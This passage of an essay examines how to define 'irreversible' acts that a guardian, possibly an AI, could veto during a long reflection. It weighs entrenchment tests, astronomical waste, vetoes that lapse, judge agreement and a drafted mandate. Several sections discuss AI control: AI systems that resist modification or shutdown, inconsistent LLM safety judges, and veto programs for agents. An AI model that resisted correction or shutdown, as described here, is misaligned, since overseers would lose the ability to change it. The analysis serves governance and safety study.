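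| Letting a species die out | No, because nobody needs to hold power to keep the species extinct |
| Adopting an unamendable charter | Probably not through its wording alone, but yes if loyal AI systems enforce it |
| Creating an AI that resists modification | Yes, unless it obeys a procedure through which most people could change it |
| Building a highway | Probably not, although the people who depend on it will soon defend it |
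| Refusing for a century to settle space | No, if the refusal expires, but possibly yes if the body that ordered it can keep renewing it |

This is close to what most supporters of a long reflection would want. It allows the highway and the refusal, and blocks the AI and the enforced charter. It also allows the extinction, which would disappoint anyone who thinks losing a species is grave.

Much of this depends on the 1,000-year horizon. Social Security has lasted since 1935, so with a 50-year horizon, a guardian that correctly predicted the programme's political strength could have blocked it. The highway might also count as irreversible, because hauliers and the owners of nearby businesses could defend it for 50 years.

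### How to spare ordinary laws

For people who later want to change a policy, it makes no difference whether anyone planned the obstacles. Roosevelt meant Social Security, the American pension programme, to be impossible to repeal. Levinson and Sachs see no reason to think that the designers of Medicare, the health programme for older Americans, planned anything similar, yet Medicare seems just as hard to remove. Letting the guardian block only deliberate entrenchment would be one way to keep it out of everyday politics, but it would have had the strange result of blocking Social Security and allowing Medicare.

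The guardian could instead carry the burden of proof. It could veto an arrangement only if it showed that the arrangement would probably survive for 1,000 years against the wishes of most people. This would protect most laws from a veto, because political scientists cannot reliably predict which ones will become entrenched. Social Security made its recipients politically active, while a welfare programme for poor families seems to have had the opposite effect and remained vulnerable to cuts. Nobody could reliably predict how entrenched either programme would be in the year 3000.

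To meet this burden, the guardian would need to identify a mechanism that removes a cause of change. Under a pension law, politicians still die, voters can still change their minds and soldiers can still disobey, so most of the original chance of change remains. A police force of AI systems that can never refuse the ruler's orders would remove disobedience by the police as a cause of change. A legislature could list a few such mechanisms in advance, including AI enforcement that cannot be switched off, copies of rulers, and citizens designed to be loyal. People could then check a proposal against the list before acting, without predicting centuries of politics.

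The list would need careful drafting. A cure for ageing would let dictators live indefinitely, but nearly everyone would want it. An AI that enforces a ban on engineered plagues may use the same machinery as one that enforces a tyranny. Finnveden and colleagues also think that some lasting stability may be necessary to prevent bad values from becoming permanent. Leaders on their way to lock-in escape velocity would begin with ordinary emergency powers and appointments, which would not be on the list.

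To deal with those early steps, the guardian could require any unusual grant of power to expire unless people voted to renew it. But if the leaders who held that power also ran the vote, the guardian would have to decide whether the vote was free.

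## Blocking an action can be irreversible too

The definitions so far apply to the actions a guardian might veto, but a veto can have permanent effects too. If a guardian blocks a medical treatment for 50 years, some patients will die who would have lived, and lifting the veto will not bring them back. If an act is blockable because it closes off options, many vetoes should be blockable too.

Sunstein argues that environmental precautions can be irreversible too. Cutting greenhouse gas emissions may prevent permanent damage to the climate, but it requires companies to spend money they can never recover on new equipment. If they turn to nuclear power, they accept a different risk of irreversible harm. Regulators therefore face "irreversibilities, not irreversibility". Sunstein quotes Anthony Fisher, one of the economists behind the redwood forest example, who found it unclear in the abstract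 whether governments should spend less on cutting emissions until they know more, or spend sooner to keep the option of protecting themselves. Sunstein thinks the answer depends on how likely and how large the losses are on each side, and that for the climate they justify greater cuts.

Regulators can reason like this because weighing losses is their job. The guardian was limited to vetoing irreversible acts so that it would not weigh losses. Yet inaction can be irreversible too, since refusing to settle space for a century permanently puts some galaxies out of reach.

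### What a century of waiting costs

The galaxies that slip away are a small part of the cost. Stars burn their fuel whether or not anyone uses the energy, and nobody can use it afterwards. Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, converts this waste into lives. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, has about 10^13 stars. With advanced technology, a computer powered by one star might perform 10^42 operations a second, and simulating a human brain takes perhaps 10^17. The number of simulated people who could live in the supercluster at once is then:

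10^13 × 10^42 / 10^17 = 10^38

If a life lasts about a century, each century of delay loses 10^38 lives, or roughly 10^29 every second. Bostrom also gives a lower figure for anyone who doubts that a simulation could be a person. With ten billion biological humans around each star, the population would be 10^23, and delay would still lose more than ten trillion lives a second.

Bostrom nevertheless ranks safety above speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay loses only a small fraction of the future, while a disaster that prevents settlement loses all of it. If a settled supercluster would last a billion years and be equally good throughout, waiting 10 million years would lose 1 per cent of the total value, the same expected loss as a 1 per cent chance of losing everything. Bostrom concludes that reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more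 than 10 million years. We can calculate the loss from shorter refusals in the same way.

| Length of the refusal | Biological lives lost | Simulated lives lost | Reduction in risk that would make up for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A century | 10^23 | 10^38 | 0.00001 percentage points |
| 10,000 years | 10^25 | 10^40 | 0.001 percentage points |
| A million years | 10^27 | 10^42 | 0.1 percentage points |

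This does not settle the question for a long reflection, which is supposed to begin only after humanity has made extinction unlikely. Waiting must then be justified by the other permanent mistakes it prevents. Bostrom's definition of existential risk covers some of these, because it includes anything that permanently and drastically curtails humanity's potential. If a century of thought made such a mistake even slightly less likely, the refusal would be worth it.

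Waiting could also add to the risk. A reader of *For A Deep Reflection*, an online essay in favour of a long reflection, pointed out in a comment that it would be catastrophic if everyone died while reflecting. If the chance of a disaster that settlers elsewhere would have survived is only 1 in 10,000 per century, then on Bostrom's arithmetic the expected loss from that disaster is a thousand times the loss from the century's wasted starlight.

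Bostrom's ranking also depends on a moral view. A total utilitarian, who wants as much well-being as possible, should always choose safety over speed. On a person-affecting view, people who never come to exist have lost nothing, and what matters is how things go for those who do. Bostrom thinks there may be at least a 1 per cent chance that some people now alive could survive to enjoy the settlement of space, perhaps for billions of subjective years. Someone who holds the person-affecting view therefore has to weigh the danger of a catastrophe against the danger that people now alive will die of old age first. A guardian's veto that lasted a century could end a 70-year-old's chance of seeing that future as permanently as extinction would.

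Smaller vetoes have the same effect. A guardian might block a cure for ageing because the cure would let dictators rule indefinitely. About 60 million people die each year, so if the cure would have saved half of them, a century-long veto would lead to 3 billion deaths. Other people would live out their lives without something they badly wanted, such as raising children on a planet of another star or altering their own minds.

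### Objections to the pause, and replies

Hanson argues in *Long Reflection Is Crazy Bad Idea* that a pause would change the people doing the reflecting. If they allowed hardly any change for centuries except what their discussions required, they would get used to a static world, and many would come to think it ideal. If ending the pause took a strong consensus, a small group could block every proposal to end it, and the pause might last forever. A refusal to settle space could therefore become permanent without anyone deciding that it should.

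Stocker (2020), in *Reflecting on the Long Reflection*, doubts that people could keep up the reflection for 10,000 years without harming individuals or the environment. Stocker also suspects that moral philosophy cannot be separated from the circumstances in which people live, so a protected vacuum may be a poor place to do it. And if there is no single best future to discover, waiting may achieve nothing. The comment on *For A Deep Reflection* adds that any step in a long argument may be wrong, so people have to test their conclusions in practice, and it favours reflecting while humanity expands.

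According to the EA Forum entry, Stocker and Hanson object that reaching safety already takes large irreversible decisions. The entry adds that reducing risk often conflicts with keeping options open, so humanity's future may not divide into a stage of becoming safe and a later stage of reflecting. In that case, by the time a guardian took office at the start of the reflection, people would already have made many of the choices it was meant to keep open.

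Ord partly agrees. In passages MichaelA collected, he grants that even a commitment to avoid catastrophe locks something in, as in MacAskill's lock-in paradox. He also thinks some ethical questions may be too urgent to wait for safety, and that people should work on those at the same time.

Ord's best reply to the charge of stagnation is that well-understood steps need not wait for the end of the reflection. MichaelA explains that the long reflection has to stop only acts that might turn out to be major irreversible mistakes, so people can go ahead with anything minor or clearly good. They could build towns on Mars and mine asteroids while still refusing to send probes to other galaxies. This answers much of Stocker's worry about philosophy in a vacuum, because people would go on experimenting. It is a weaker answer to Hanson, who thinks many small changes add up to large ones.

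The pause might also be much shorter than its critics assume. *For A Deep Reflection* argues that reflection with the help of AI might make more progress in a few years than humans could in 1,000. A ten-year refusal would lose a tenth as much as a century-long one, and a static culture would hardly have time to form. This is probably the strongest reply to Hanson, but people would have to build extremely capable AI before they had reflected on whether to, and billions of people might take far longer to accept a conclusion than an AI took to reach it.

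None of these replies removes the losses from waiting. A guardian's founders would still need a rule for dealing with those losses, and they could try at least three.

### Counting only acts

The founders could decide that only acts, never omissions, count as irreversible. The guardian could then block the launch of a probe but not a refusal to launch one, however great the loss from refusing. This rule fits a veto-only guardian well, because to forbid a refusal to settle space, the guardian would have to order somebody to settle it, and it may not give such orders.

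Maintaining a refusal usually requires action. To keep everyone out of space for a century, governments would need a treaty, inspectors, and craft that could intercept a probe. A would-be settler could ask the guardian to veto the treaty, because signing it is an action that would put about 300 galaxies beyond humanity's reach. The treaty's supporters would reply that they had only agreed not to act.

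If the definition exempted all acts that only prevent other acts, it would protect the treaty and the guardian's own vetoes, but also a permanent, AI-enforced ban on opposition parties. The exemption would have to be limited to measures against acts that the guardian could have blocked anyway. It would then cover the treaty if the launches it prevented were irreversible, but it wouldn't cover the ban, because founding a party is reversible.

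People could still disguise an act as an omission. A builder might program a probe to launch every New Year's Day unless somebody cancelled the launch, then not cancel it. The guardian could counter this by treating the programming as the act, if it noticed in time. It could do nothing about genuine omissions, such as neglecting the only working off switch for a dangerous AI.

With that exemption, the limit still restricts the guardian's veto. The guardian ignores losses from waiting, so it never has to compare the galaxies lost by waiting with those lost by launching. If a cure for ageing counted as irreversible, the guardian could block it for 1,000 years without exceeding its powers.

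### Comparing the losses

A guardian that counted what is lost by waiting might block an act only if the act would close off more than the veto would. Sometimes the comparison is easy. If a faction wants to claim all 20 billion galaxies within reach, blocking the claim for a century puts about 300 of them out of reach, while allowing it takes all 20 billion away from everyone else.

Now suppose that the faction sends probes, at very nearly the speed of light, only to the 300 galaxies that would otherwise pass out of reach during the century. If the guardian blocks the launch, nobody will ever have those galaxies, and if it permits the launch, the faction will have them forever. The rest of humanity loses all 300 either way, so the guardian cannot choose by counting lost galaxies. It has to decide whether the galaxies are better settled by this faction or left empty. A total utilitarian who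 expected the settlers to be happy would permit the launch, and someone who expected them to create a great deal of suffering would block it.

The cure for ageing is harder still, because the guardian would have to compare billions of deaths with some chance of a permanent dictatorship. This rule turns the limit into a general power to weigh outcomes, and the guardian would be using values that people were still debating.

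If an act must first pass a separate test of irreversibility, comparing the losses from the act and the veto can only take vetoes away from the guardian. But the guardian would still gain discretion over what to permit. It could let an ally launch probes on the grounds that stopping them would cause too great a loss, then estimate a smaller loss when a rival proposed the same launch. The founders could require the act's losses to be at least 1,000 times the veto's, which would leave fewer close cases, but the guardian would still estimate both.

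### Vetoes that can be lifted

The remaining possibility is to allow only vetoes that people can later lift. For example, a veto might last ten years and then lapse unless people renewed it. This approach relies on the fact that people can usually resume a blocked project but can't recall a launched probe.

Once a veto is lifted, people can act again, but they do not get back what they lost while it was in force. During a ten-year veto, about 30 galaxies pass out of reach, and a patient with five years to live dies. If the rule required every effect of a veto to be reversible, it would forbid nearly all vetoes, so it can require only that the prohibition itself be reversible.

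Much then depends on how people lift it. Suppose that everyone votes on whether to go on refusing to settle space.

| Voting rule | Votes that can keep the refusal going | Votes needed to end it |
|---|---|---|
| It continues until everyone agrees to end it | Any one voter | All |
| It continues until two-thirds vote to end it | Just over one-third | Two-thirds |
| It lapses unless a majority renews it | Just over half | Half |
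| It lapses unless two-thirds renew it | Two-thirds | Just over one-third |

Hanson's endless pause is a danger under the first two rules, because a minority can prolong the refusal against everyone else's wishes. The last rule prevents that but lets a minority end the refusal, and one lapse might be enough for someone to launch probes that nobody can catch. With ten-year terms, a refusal must be renewed nine times to last a century. If each renewal has a 90 per cent chance of passing, the refusal has only about a 39 per cent chance of lasting that long, and about a 0.003 per cent chance of lasting 1,000 years. A rule that keeps the guardian's power temporary would therefore probably end a long reflection early.

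A requirement that vetoes lapse is still a limit, and the guardian can follow it without weighing outcomes. But it limits only how long a veto lasts, not what the guardian may block. Without a separate definition of irreversibility, the guardian could block a highway for ten years as easily as a probe. Voters would weigh the outcomes whenever a veto came up for renewal. People who had died waiting for a blocked treatment could not vote, but the voters are still a better choice for this than the guardian.

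## Whether any definition gives a bright line

Even a guardian whose vetoes lapse after ten years needs a definition of what it may block. The table compares six candidates. "Depends" means that the verdict depends on facts or forecasts that reasonable people could dispute. "Beyond repair" is the strict physical sense, in which no later effort could restore what the act destroyed. The table uses a horizon of 100 years for recovery time and 1,000 years for entrenchment. For reachability, it applies the yes-or-no version, in which all humanity works together, the description of the world omits trivial details, and the baseline is doing nothing.

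| | Entropy | Beyond repair | Recovery time | Option value | Reachability | Entrenchment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launching self-replicating probes | Block | Depends | Block | Block | Depends | Block |
| Letting a species die out | Block | Depends | Block | Depends | Depends | Permit |
| Adopting an unamendable charter | Block | Permit | Block | Depends | Permit | Depends |
| Creating an AI that resists modification | Block | Depends | Block | Block | Depends | Block |
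| Building a highway | Block | Depends | Block | Permit | Permit | Permit |
| Refusing for a century to settle space | Block | Block | Block | Permit | Permit | Permit |
| *Can people apply it before the act?* | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| *Does it catch the grave cases?* | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No | Partly |
| *Does it spare ordinary life?* | No | No | No | Partly | Partly | Yes |
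| *Does it ignore wording and splitting?* | Yes | Partly | No | No | No | No |
| *Is it independent of disputed values?* | Yes | Partly | Partly | No | Partly | Partly |

The entropy definition meets four of the five requirements, but it is useless because the guardian could use it to block everything. Under the recovery-time definition, the guardian couldn't block the highway if only the land under it counted. Under the reachability definition, the guardian can't block the charter, because the charter would end if everyone stopped obeying it at once.

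Most of the definitions fail the requirement about wording and splitting. Entropy passes because the entropy of a hundred small steps adds up to that of one large step. Under the other definitions, people can usually divide or describe an act so that no single part looks irreversible.

### Natural, stipulated and agreed lines

"Bright line" can mean three things. A natural line exists whether or not anyone has drawn it, like the temperature at which water freezes. A stipulated line exists because somebody with authority chose it, like a voting age of 18. An agreed line is one that independent judges would apply in the same way before the act, just as they would agree on whether a contract has a signature.

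The cosmological event horizon is a natural line, but it divides places rather than acts. Two other candidates are mathematically sharp. If nothing depends on chance, a state is either reachable or not, and an arrangement's total hazard is either finite or infinite. But somebody has to write the list of states, and nobody can observe a total hazard in advance, so we may not know on which side of the line an act falls.

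A legislature can easily set a clear line by stipulating a time horizon, a repair cost or a probability, but a slightly different number may give very different results. The small veto program that Kang and colleagues built for AI agents blocks any action with a reversibility score below 0.80. In a test on logged airline decisions, at least one proposed action passed in 36.6 per cent of cases. Raising the cut-off to 0.85 reduced this to 17.6 per cent, while lowering it to 0.70 changed nothing. In a separate run, the plans that the program approved had only four different scores, the lowest being 0.81. The people who assigned the scores therefore had as much influence over what passed as the people who chose the cut-off.

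A carefully calculated number may do no better than a crude ban. On airline tasks, a version of the program that blocked almost every change improved results by 0.087 points, about as much as the full version's 0.080. Formal definitions can also depend on a word that requires judgment. *Revisable by Design* also counts an action as irreversible if the cost of compensating for it is "prohibitive", so someone must decide what counts as prohibitive.

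The best example of an agreed line is a clause that forbids its own amendment, though such clauses are a poor guide to what will last. None of the tests for lasting effects clearly provides an agreed line.

### Rules and standards

Lawyers distinguish rules, whose content is set in advance, from standards, whose content is decided when an official applies them. A speed limit is a rule, and "drive at a reasonable speed" is a standard. According to *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow 1992), rules usually take more work to write, because someone has to decide what they should require before any case arises. Standards usually take more work to use, because drivers have to guess what a court will consider reasonable and the court then has to decide. People are also more likely to follow the law if they can easily find out what it requires.

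A standard, in Kaplow's sense, gets its content after people have acted. That works for driving, because fining one reckless driver shows others what counts as reckless. After an irreversible act, a ruling comes too late. The guardian would have to interpret the standard just before each act, and so would define the limit on its own veto. A separate court could interpret it instead, but then the court would have the discretion. These problems favour rules, even though working out a rule is most worthwhile when it will apply to thousands of similar cases, and launches to other galaxies may be rare.

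A rule need not be short. Kaplow distinguishes when a law gets its content from how detailed it is. A tax code can run to thousands of pages and still be settled before anyone files a return. A guardian's mandate could likewise set different figures for probes, treaties and AI systems. It would still block some harmless acts and miss some harmful ones, but people could see in advance which ones.

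International environmental law has mostly relied on something closer to a standard. Under the Rio Declaration of 1992, states should not use scientific uncertainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against "serious or irreversible damage". This leaves open what counts as such damage, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* points out. Turner and Hartzell, in *The Lack of Clarity in the Precautionary Principle*, find every form of the principle vague and ambiguous. The encyclopedia also reports Martin Peterson's harsher view that a principle has no content unless it gives a precise instruction for every input. Defenders reply that a principle is not a rule, and that officials have to work out what it requires in each context.

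That is a reasonable defence when voters can remove the officials, but a weaker one for a guardian they cannot vote out.

A vague limit can still exclude something. The philosopher Daniel Steel argues that even weak precautionary principles rule out some ways of making decisions, such as doing nothing until the evidence is complete. Similarly, a guardian that could veto only "irreversible" acts could not openly block a highway for being ugly. It would have to claim that the highway would do permanent damage, and its opponents could challenge that claim.

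### Borderline cases

Anyone who calls a charter irreversible because it would last 10,000 years will probably say the same of a charter that would last one day less. Repeating this step about 3.65 million times leads to the conclusion that a charter lasting no time is irreversible. Philosophers call this the sorites paradox, after the Greek word for a heap, because the original version removes grains from a heap of sand one at a time.

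A fixed horizon of 1,000 years answers the argument that a single day can never make a difference, because at the cutoff it does. But a test that asks whether most people would "probably" be "unable" to end an arrangement can face the same kind of argument again, because both of those words are vague.

A buffer zone would replace one disputed line with two. The guardian could block arrangements that would clearly last too long, permit those that clearly would not, and refer the rest to a vote, but it would still have to decide which cases are clear. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on vagueness describes this as higher-order vagueness, meaning that "borderline case" has borderline cases of its own. Twilight, for example, falls between day and night, but no exact moment separates it from day.

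Courts work with vague laws. Endicott (1997), in *The Use of Vague Language in Law and Adjudication*, argues that judges often cannot decide a case by giving effect to what the law requires, because the law doesn't settle it, and that they cannot always decide like cases alike. Endicott adds in *Vagueness in Law* (2000) that the law itself is vague, not just its language, which suggests that better drafting could not remove all the vagueness. Endicott nevertheless denies that this makes the rule of law unattainable, and regards settling unresolved disputes as a separate duty of judges.

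A law can be hard to apply to borderline cases and still be useful in clear ones. For a guardian, the effect of vagueness depends largely on the default, as it does with acts too complicated to assess. If the guardian must permit everything that isn't clearly irreversible, vagueness reduces humanity's protection somewhat but doesn't give the guardian any more power.

The philosopher Roy Sorensen claims that judges systematically lie in borderline cases. Lanius disputes this in *Has Vagueness Really No Function in Law?*. A guardian could avoid lying in such cases by admitting that the definition doesn't settle the matter and letting the act go ahead.

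Sorensen's distinction between vagueness and generality is more useful to people drafting a mandate, because a rule can be broad without being vague. "Any craft that leaves the Solar System" is general enough to cover craft with engines nobody has invented yet, but it has few borderline cases. "A dangerous probe" is vague because it has many.

### Whether judges agree

An experiment can test agreement by giving independent judges the same acts and counting how often their verdicts match. The closest study for irreversibility is Waghmare and Sufi's review of software tools, in which about half the ratings matched a draft. They had planned to compare three people's ratings, but only Sufi completed a set. Sufi rated nine of the 150 selected tools individually, approved an AI's suggestions for 139 in batches, and left two unrated for lack of evidence.

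Most of the review's changes to the draft moved tools toward irreversibility. In the sample, the number of tools classed as fully restorable fell from 31 to two, and the number classed as irreversible rose from 34 to 65. Waghmare and Sufi also translated the tool makers' safety labels into the same five classes and compared them with the draft. The two differed for 118 of 481 tools, and for 61 of these the difference would have determined whether an AI agent had to ask permission.

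AI agents may rarely take irreversible actions in everyday use. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that the company's AI model, Claude, classified 998,481 actions by AI agents and found that 0.8 per cent appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. This figure depends on Claude's judgment because Anthropic's staff could not inspect the underlying data by hand. In Waghmare and Sufi's draft, 21.5 per cent of tools were irreversible, but that figure does not measure how often agents use them.

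In *The Saturation Trap and the Subjectivity of Intervention Timing* (2026), three people used the same guidelines to decide which of 56 actions by an AI agent called for someone to intervene. A guardian has to make that decision too, although it differs from deciding which actions are irreversible. The three people flagged 8, 6 and 15 actions. No action was flagged by all three, and only six were flagged by two. Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, was 0.35, 0.09 and −0.18 for the three pairs.

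With judges like these, the voting rule would matter more than the guidelines. If all three had to agree, the guardian could not have intervened in any of the 56 actions. It could have intervened in six if a majority were enough, and in 23 if one judge were enough. This is a small sample, but it shows how requiring unanimity could unintentionally abolish a veto.

AI judges can also change their verdicts when a policy is reworded without changing its meaning. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) tested four AI models that judged agents' behaviour and found that, even on clear cases, such rewording added between 2.7 and 21.5 percentage points to the share of verdicts that changed. In one example, an agent had correctly refused a plainly illegal request. The judge called this unsafe under the original policy and in three reruns, but safe when an irrelevant exception was moved to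 the front of the policy. Stronger models may be more consistent. The founders could also give an AI guardian its mandate in several wordings and cancel any veto that depended on a particular wording.

Before signing the mandate, the founders could have independent panels judge several hundred hypothetical acts, then rewrite or drop any clause on which the panels disagreed. Agreement would show which parts of the mandate people could hold the guardian to, but it would not prove the verdicts right, since judges can share a mistake.

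### A closed list

Instead of defining irreversibility, the founders could list the forbidden acts, much as the night-watchman essay does. Everyone could read the list before acting, and if the guardian blocked something not on it, people could see at once that it had exceeded its powers. The founders would still need to agree on which acts were grave, but the guardian would not have to decide that in each case.

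New technology soon makes a list incomplete. Britain used to control recreational drugs mainly by listing substances and chemical families. Chemists kept altering molecules to make legal substitutes, so in 2016 Parliament banned the supply of almost anything that affects the mind. That ban would have covered far too much without its own list of exceptions, which includes alcohol, tobacco, coffee and medicines.

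People can also divide a forbidden act into steps that the list allows. If the list bans launching self-replicating probes, a faction could launch a craft that carries a general-purpose workshop but cannot copy itself, then send it the missing software by radio ten years later.

Small risks can escape the veto in the same way. *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle* explains that a precautionary rule that allows trade-offs seems to need a threshold, or a proviso that some differences in catastrophic risk are small enough to overlook. If a guardian overlooks any act with a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, a thousand such independent acts together have a 63 per cent chance of causing at least one.

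One remedy is to judge each step in light of earlier ones. In Waghmare and Sufi's system, once an AI agent has read data, any attempt to send something to an unapproved destination counts as irreversible. They replayed recorded runs in which attackers had tried to misuse an agent. The rule would have required permission for the harmful action in all 29 cases where they could identify one, compared with 18 under a simpler rule based on whether an action reads or changes data. Across 1,209 harmless runs, it would have required permission 1,904 times, compared with 1,895 under the simpler rule. All 11 extra detections depended on treating visits to web pages as a way for data to leak.

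This works in software because the system can keep a complete record of what the agent has done. A guardian would need a similar record for every faction on Earth, which would mean much more surveillance than reading a proposed treaty or inspecting a rocket.

### A combined mandate

The following mandate is a construction from the definitions already discussed, not an existing proposal. It has a short list for the clear cases and a test with stated figures for everything else. The guardian may block these acts:

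1. Launching a craft that can build copies of itself and would leave the Solar System, unless it obeys a public recall signal.
2. Adopting a law or treaty with a clause that no procedure can amend.
3. Activating an AI system that can maintain and defend itself, unless a public procedure can change it or shut it down.
4. Releasing anything designed to kill more than a tenth of humanity.

For any other act, the guardian has to convince an independent court that all of these conditions hold:

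| What the test states | Condition |
|---|---|
| Horizon | The resulting arrangement would last at least 1,000 years |
| Probability | The chance of this is more than 50 per cent |
| Scale | The arrangement would bind at least a tenth of humanity, or keep everyone else out of at least 1,000 galaxies |
| Whose abilities count | Even if 60 per cent of the adults it binds or excludes wanted to end it, they could not do so with technology that exists when the court rules |

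Counting only existing technology means the court need not predict future inventions, though it will sometimes block acts that people could eventually have undone. Omissions do not count, and steps in a single plan count as one act. Measures that only prevent blockable acts are exempt if they expire after ten years unless people renew them, as the guardian's vetoes do. If the court is in doubt, the act goes ahead.

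The lines in the list are stipulated, and judges would probably agree on how to apply them in most cases. The general test also has stipulated figures, but judges could easily disagree about whether an act meets them. They could also easily disagree about how to apply the rule about single plans, because people can hide their plans.

The mandate mostly handles the test actions as supporters of a long reflection would want. It blocks the unamendable charter and probes that ignore a recall signal. If the charter instead allowed amendments only when every country agreed, the list would not cover it, but the general test would if loyal AI systems enforced the charter. The mandate permits the highway, since 60 per cent of adults could have it removed. It also permits a century without space settlement, as long as people keep renewing the treaty that enforces it.

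Like the entrenchment test, this definition gives the wrong answer about the species for anyone who considers extinction a grave loss. Adding extinction to the list would help only in some cases. If thousands of farmers each destroy a little of the animals' habitat, no single act causes the extinction. The guardian could block a large project from starting until someone had stored living cells from the animals, but it could not order anyone to collect them.

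The figures also exclude some grave acts from the general test. The guardian could not use it against a tyranny certain to last 900 years and then end. It also could not use it against an act with a 40 per cent chance of creating a 1,000-year dictatorship, though two independent acts of this kind would have a 64 per cent chance of creating at least one. Lowering the probability threshold to 5 per cent would cover each of those two acts, but the court would then have to decide whether a remote danger was nearer 4 per cent or 6, and independent judges would be unlikely to agree.

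The mandate blocks an AI that resists modification, but the guardian may itself be such an AI. If only a consensus of the major powers could change the guardian, it would satisfy the list, because there would be a public procedure for changing it. It would fail the general test, because a single power could prevent a change that 60 per cent of adults wanted. The founders could exempt the guardian from the test, but this would give it a permanence they denied to everyone else. They could instead let 60 per cent of adults change it, but then the same majority could switch off the guardian before seizing the galaxies.
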